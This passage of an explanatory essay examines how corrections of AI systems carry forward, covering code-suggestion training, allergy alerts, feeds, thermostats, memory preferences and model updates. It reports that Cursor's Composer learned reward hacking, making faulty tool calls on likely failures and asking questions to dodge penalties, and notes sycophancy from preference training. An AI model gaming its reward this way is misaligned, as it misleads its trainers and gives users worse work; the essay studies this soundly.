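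The test also relied on a very consistent simulated user, which always had clear preferences and corrected every draft that didn't meet them. Real people sometimes leave a sentence they dislike because they are in a hurry, and CIPHER would treat the lack of edits as confirmation that it had used the right preference.

Gao and colleagues asked three people to edit some of the summaries, and these editors left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged. But the researchers had told them which preferences to enforce, so the result doesn't show how well the method learns people's own preferences.

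### Training on accepted and rejected code

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses its customers' choices to retrain its model. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on these choices through reinforcement learning (RL), which gives each of the model's outputs a numerical reward and adjusts the model to increase that reward.

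In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is therefore positive only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This is the same calculation as Horvitz's threshold for LookOut, with a penalty of 0.25 for an unwanted suggestion and a benefit of 0.75 for a wanted one. LookOut users could set the threshold themselves, whereas Cursor sets it for everyone through the rewards. Cursor's real rewards are more complicated and also depend on the length of the suggestion.

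Suppose that a programmer rejects a line that converts a distance to miles. The rejection passes through these steps:

1. The editor sends the company a record of the suggestion and the rejection.
2. The training software calculates which small changes to the weights would have made that suggestion more likely, and multiplies them by the reward. Because the reward is negative, the result makes the suggestion less likely.
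3. It combines this with the results from other users and updates the model.
4. The company releases the new version to users and collects their responses to it.

Fresh responses matter because the calculation is valid only for suggestions from the version being trained. Releasing a version and gathering the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The rejection slightly affects later suggestions for all users. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million in each cycle, although many produce no suggestion. The programmer who rejected the line could easily see it again that afternoon. Adding "use metric units" to the coding assistant's instruction file would be a more direct way to prevent this in one project.

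Like the warehouse algorithm that learned when workers switched boxes, Tab learns without its users having to do anything extra. The company says that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 30 of 79, so about 21 fewer rejected suggestions would interrupt their work. The company's figures don't show whether the accepted code was any good.

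### What an accepted suggestion leaves out

Programmers often accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, or accept it because fixing it is quicker than typing the line themselves. A record of acceptances counts both as successes. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally trained Copilot, its competing assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Such suggestions are easy to accept but save little work.

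GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. It reports that a newer model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Before releasing a model that suggests edits, GitHub tries it on test cases, then on its own and Microsoft's engineers, and finally on a small share of customers' requests. In the last stage, it tracks how often people accept or hide the suggestions.

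Code can also stay in a project because nobody has checked it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts a suggestion with a security flaw despite having the expertise to notice it. The training data would count this as a success, and so would a measure of retained code if the flaw stayed hidden for a year. To catch the flaw, a company would need evidence that doesn't depend on the programmer noticing it, such as security tests or later bug reports.

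Rejections are ambiguous too, because the programmer may have wanted a different line or may have been thinking about something else when a good suggestion appeared.

Cursor uses a wider set of measures for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing that it had not become worse. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are again the company's own figures.

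The model also learned ways to earn rewards without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and the training process originally discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a faulty call on tasks it was likely to fail, so the failure never counted. Cursor fixed this by treating faulty calls as failures.

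Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. A question can be what the user needs, so the problem was hard to see in any single conversation. Cursor noticed it because the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward.

Fewer complaints could be similarly misleading, because an assistant can avoid them by agreeing with the user. Lee cites research by Sharma and colleagues that links sycophancy to training on people's preferences. If Composer learned to please users, unfounded objections would influence the code that everyone gets. Measuring whether edits last offers some protection, since people tend to remove code that doesn't work.

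Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Rejecting a line would then mainly affect the suggestions that the programmer's colleagues receive. Colleagues are more likely than strangers to want the same change, but any who didn't want it would find no record of it in a note or file.

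## What the cases share and when a correction should last

Some of the overrides described so far affect only one decision, while others retrain a model for everyone. In the table, "told" means the user learns how far a correction reaches or how long it lasts. A dash means the correction doesn't affect later decisions, so there is nothing to announce or undo.

| Case | What the user can do | Scope | How long it lasts | Is the user told? | Can it be undone? | Strongest evidence on outcomes |
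|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice experiments | Keep or change a first answer | This decision | One question | – | – | Across 106 experiments, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone |
| Adjustable forecasts | Move or replace a number | This decision | One forecast | – | – | More people used the model, but their changes rarely improved it |
| Drug-allergy alerts | Override, usually with a reason | This decision | One order | – | – | In intensive care, 11.5 potential or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, 0.6 per 100 appropriate ones |
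| Child-protection and bail scores | Decide against the score | This case | One decision | – | – | Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points |
| Contesting a decision in the EU | Ask a person to reconsider, or have data corrected | This case, or this person if the data change | One decision, or as long as the record stands | Article 22(3) does not specify | A record can change again | Professionals who could override a biased AI did not prevent discrimination |
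| "Not interested" | Reject a video | This user | Until later viewing outweighs it | No | Sometimes, by watching the topic again | In a small TikTok test, cooking videos made up 4.75% of the feed, against 30.5% for accounts that kept watching them |
| Facebook and Instagram feeds in the Netherlands | Choose a feed without profiling | This user | Until the user changes it | Yes, as a setting | Yes | None yet on how many people use it |
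| Chat assistants | Ask for a change in words | This conversation, or this user through a memory note | Until the conversation ends or the user deletes the note | If the product shows its notes | Yes, for notes | After 10 exchanges, most of the 2024 models tested followed a preference less than 10% of the time |
| Cursor's code suggestions | Accept or reject | All users | Until later training changes the model | In general, not for each rejection | No | The company reports a 28% higher acceptance rate, but not whether the code was better |

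A user's power over one decision is a poor predictor of how the system behaves afterward. A judge can set aside any bail recommendation, but the algorithm's method for scoring the next defendant doesn't change. A programmer who rejects one suggested line of code has little at stake, but the rejection slightly changes the model for everyone. The corrections that affect the most people, like the programmer's, are also the hardest to inspect and undo.

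Researchers have the best evidence about corrections with the narrowest scope, because they can immediately compare a single answer or forecast with the truth. To learn whether a lasting correction helped, they would have to follow people for weeks and compare them with others whose correction had expired. Most studies of feeds and assistants therefore show whether the system changed, but not whether the user was better off.

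### One override, several possible reasons

Systems usually record that a user overrode a recommendation, but rarely record a reliable reason. Suppose that a doctor overrides an allergy alert. At least four explanations are possible, and each calls for a different response:

| Reason | Example | What should change | Scope and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | The patient needs the drug today and has no safer alternative | Nothing | This order |
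| Wrong fact | The record lists an allergy the patient does not have | The allergy list | This patient, for every doctor, unless new evidence appears |
| Standing preference | The doctor wants the warning beside the order, without an interruption | The doctor's settings | This doctor, until the doctor changes them |
| Faulty rule | The software links two drugs that do not cause the same reaction | The rule | All doctors and patients |

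If the hospital mistakes an exception for a wrong fact, it deletes a real allergy from the record. If it mistakes a faulty rule for an exception, every doctor has to keep overriding the same alert.

Counting overrides can help a little. When many doctors override the same alert, the rule may be faulty, and when one doctor overrides many alerts that others accept, the cause may be that doctor's preference. But where doctors override nearly everything, as in Alabama, these patterns mean little.

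*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends keeping corrections in place so that people don't have to repeat them, and letting people change a correction they made by mistake. It also recommends learning from corrections "when it makes sense", which leaves open the hardest question of when a system should learn from them.

Users who correct an assistant in words can state the scope, for example "in this project". Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, built software that turns such messages into rules for coding assistants. The software first works out whether a request should persist, then records the behaviour the user wants, where it applies and any exceptions. It doesn't activate a rule if the meaning or scope stays unclear. The user's current instructions always override older rules.

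Zhou and colleagues also tested whether giving an assistant access to past corrections is enough to change its behaviour. From records of real conflicts between users and coding assistants, they prepared 19 tasks with 29 preferences to check, and ran six models on them:

| What the assistant received | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
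| Every rule, in ordinary language | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, in ordinary language | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with a check on the result | 70.1% |

Assistants sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it in the finished work. Selecting the relevant rules made almost no difference, but adding explicit conditions and checks helped considerably. The test was small, and the researchers chose the tasks themselves. In a larger test with simulated users, the full system broke fewer preferences than every alternative, but one model still broke 68.8% of them on one set of tasks.

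Even a standing preference has exceptions. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations written by a language model. The user makes the same request in both situations, but the assistant should follow a stored preference in only one. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one version the user can afford a hand-poured cup, and in the other they have only enough credit for the self-service urn. In the second version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and buy coffee at another shop later.

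Eight recent models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs. Lu and colleagues left out answers that covered both possibilities, such as one drink for people with enough credit and another for everyone else. Some of those answers may have been sensible, so the true failure rate could be lower.

A stored preference can also narrow what users see without causing an obvious mistake. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took preferences from real conversations and discarded those that overstated what the user had said. They also excluded conversations mostly about tasks such as translating or summarising, because such requests usually express a temporary need. They then asked models open questions on related subjects, ten times each. For about 34% of the questions, all ten answers amounted to the same suggestion when the models had memory, compared with about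 6% without it.

### Temporary changes learned as habits

Doctors and video viewers often have to repeat corrections that did not last. The opposite failure occurs when a system keeps applying a change that the user meant to be temporary. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes this problem with the Nest, the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. The original version built a heating and cooling schedule from about a week of the household's temperature adjustments, then kept adapting it. The researchers interviewed 23 people from 19 households in 2012, and ten of the interviewees also kept a diary for three weeks.

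One man was happy with his Nest thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. He had turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter was visiting because she disliked the heat. The thermostat then added the lower temperature to its daily schedule. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he said. The thermostat could not distinguish a guest's visit from a change of routine.

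Another participant had the opposite complaint, that the Nest dropped his adjustments too soon. When he set the temperature to 75 degrees for the evening, he wanted it to stay there, but the Nest changed it back.

Users also struggled to repair what the Nest had learned. After one man deleted the temporary changes from his schedule, the thermostat seemed to stop learning. He assumed it was his fault and entered the schedule by hand. Another participant would not let the Nest learn because he thought his family often set the temperature too high or too low.

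The Nest's learning worked better for people with regular habits. Yang and Newman list nine participants who thought it remembered their settings well enough and eight who thought it learned badly. Many of the nine kept a steady schedule or temperature. Most participants were technically skilled men with fairly high incomes, so the study can't show how common either experience was.

The researchers propose "exception flagging", in which the system learns from ordinary use unless the user marks a change as temporary. This would take one extra press during the daughter's visit. But people may not know at the time whether a change is an exception, and it is unclear when the system should ask them later. Threads does the opposite with Dear Algo requests, which expire after three days unless the user's later behaviour reinforces them.

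### A threshold for carrying a correction forward

A system that doesn't know why a user overrode it can still estimate whether the same reason will apply next time. The rule given here is an illustration with invented values, not a finding from any of the studies. Let p be the probability that the reason recurs, b the gain from carrying the correction forward if it does, and c the loss if it does not. The average value of carrying it forward is:

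p × b − (1 − p) × c

By the same reasoning as Horvitz's threshold for offering help, the system should carry the correction forward only if:

p > c ÷ (b + c)

For an unwanted video, b might be one avoided annoyance and c one missed video the user would have enjoyed. If b and c are both 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the feed should hide a similar video if the user is more likely than not to reject it too.

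For an allergy alert, b is the benefit of avoiding one interruption and c is the expected harm from losing one useful warning. If b is 1 and c is 200, the threshold is 200 ÷ 201, or about 0.995. If the Alabama hospital suppressed the 52,776 alerts about drugs that patients had received since the allergy was recorded, and 99.5% of those alerts were unnecessary, about 264 useful warnings would disappear. The harm would roughly cancel the benefit of the avoided interruptions.

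The value of c also depends on whether doctors act on the alert. If a reaction is 20,000 times as bad as an interruption, but the alert would prevent it only once in 100 cases, the expected loss from suppressing the alert is 200 times the harm of an interruption. This loss is larger in a hospital where doctors act on alerts more often.

The threshold can differ between two people who press the same button. Someone trying to stop gambling loses little when the feed hides a harmless betting video but gains a lot when it hides a tempting one. With b at 9 and c at 1, the threshold is 0.1, so the feed should keep hiding betting videos even when the person probably won't object to the next one.

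### How expiry dates, narrower scope and questions change the sum

An expiry date helps when the reason for a correction becomes less likely to apply over time. Suppose someone rejects cooking videos, and the feed has one chance a month to show another. The probability that the person still doesn't want it is 90% in the first month and falls by 10 percentage points each month. With b and c both at 1, hiding the videos for four months is worth 2.0 in total, but hiding them for nine months is worth 0 because the later losses cancel the earlier gains.

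Narrowing a correction's scope helps when a mistake would do serious harm in only some situations. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens when an assistant's memory contains the line "Prefers short, simple answers". The test used 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety. Without that line, five models left out at least one critical point in 4% to 16% of their answers. With it, they did so in 12% to 64%, and most of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

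A user who wants short answers about films has not asked the assistant to leave out a warning about carbon monoxide. With b at 1, the threshold is 0.5 if the harm from a mistake is 1, but about 0.98 if the harm is 50. The assistant could therefore apply the preference freely to films and much more cautiously to safety. However, if a correction applies narrowly, users have to repeat it in each new context where they want it.

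Brevity only partly explained the omissions, since one model fitted a warning about where to place a generator into 23 words. Cahyono also tested two remedies when the user asked for a simple answer and the memory described an anxious person who preferred brevity. Telling the models to keep important information and disclose any gaps mainly led them to disclose the gaps. Having them list the essential points before they saw the user's profile restored more of the missing content in four of the five models. Language models graded the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

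Asking the user helps most when the system is unsure. If the user answers correctly, the value of asking is p × b − k, where k is the burden of the question. For the unwanted video, with k at 0.2, asking is the best choice when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. For an allergy alert, the question is itself an interruption, so asking before every order doesn't reduce interruptions. Asking helps only if one answer applies to many later orders and doctors don't dismiss the question as quickly as they dismiss the alert.

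Telling users about a stored correction and making it easy to undo reduces the harm a mistake does. If someone can see that a feed is hiding cooking videos and restore them with one click, c might fall from 1 to 0.25 and the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2.

### When an update undoes what users have learned

An update that corrects an AI for all users can disrupt what they have learned about when to override it. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that an update can be more or less compatible with users' experience. A workshop paper on the same research, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a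 version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes about elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game:

1. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time.
2. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could also have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing.
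3. Marvin failed on objects with certain visible features, such as blue squares, so workers could learn when to override it.
4. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update made Marvin right 85% of the time. For some workers it only removed errors, and for others it also added new ones.

Workers did better after an update that added no errors. When the update added errors in new places, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version, until they learned the new pattern.

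A calculation with invented numbers of errors shows why. Suppose that 20 of 100 objects are blue squares, and a worker accepts Marvin's advice on everything else:

| Version of Marvin | Accuracy | Worker's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Original: wrong on all 20 blue squares | 80% | $3.20 |
| Compatible update: wrong on 15 blue squares | 85% | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update: wrong on 10 blue squares and 5 other objects | 85% | $2.20 |

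With the compatible update, the worker can later learn which five blue squares are safe to accept and earn $3.40. With the incompatible one, the worker loses more on the five new errors than they can earn back by relying on old habits. The researchers deliberately made mistakes expensive, and workers had no knowledge of their own to help them spot one. A doctor might notice some of the new mistakes sooner.

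Frequent updates, such as Cursor's, could make this learning harder because programmers may have little time to find out where one version fails. But the changes between versions may be too small for users to notice.

### Making updates compatible

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. In the invented example, the incompatible update keeps 75 of the old model's 80 correct answers, so it scores 94%. An update can therefore score high and still introduce errors that matter to users.

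The researchers also simulated updates for predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. They trained each old model on 200 examples and each new one on 5,000. The new models performed better overall, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Ordinary training rewards a correct answer equally whether or not the old model already gave it.

Their remedy is an extra penalty during training:

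total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old model got right

A larger λ makes the new model preserve more of the old model's correct answers, but can make it less accurate overall. In the simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more.

Users trust a system on different cases, so one penalty may not suit everyone. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user. Some versions improved the trade-off on average and others worsened it, with large differences between users. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles and Denton, 2023) develops a compatibility measure for models that rank patients by risk instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Training for compatibility raised this measure by 0.019 while preserving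 the model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. The gain is small, and the abstract reports no test of whether it helped clinicians.

Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives an example in which an old version of Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor answered with the howler monkey. Across six updates, no single signal reliably predicted which correct answers would be lost, so developers can't assume that the old model's least confident answers are the ones at risk.

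Refusing an update also has a downside. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether search results are relevant. With one method, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but going back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. Larger model updates could severely disrupt instructions written for an earlier model. Memory notes and project instruction files are also instructions to a model, so a user's correction could stop working after an update even though its text has not changed.

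Updates can also change how users feel about a system without changing how often they override it. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) gave participants the same recommendations about mushrooms or loans but changed the explanations halfway through. Participants noticed the change, but the researchers found no reliable effect on how often they followed the advice. In the loan task, where participants had some knowledge of their own, trust and satisfaction shifted with how well the new explanations matched what they already believed. A developer relying on satisfaction surveys could therefore mistake a more agreeable explanation for a better update, and would need to check separately whether users still override the recommendations they should.
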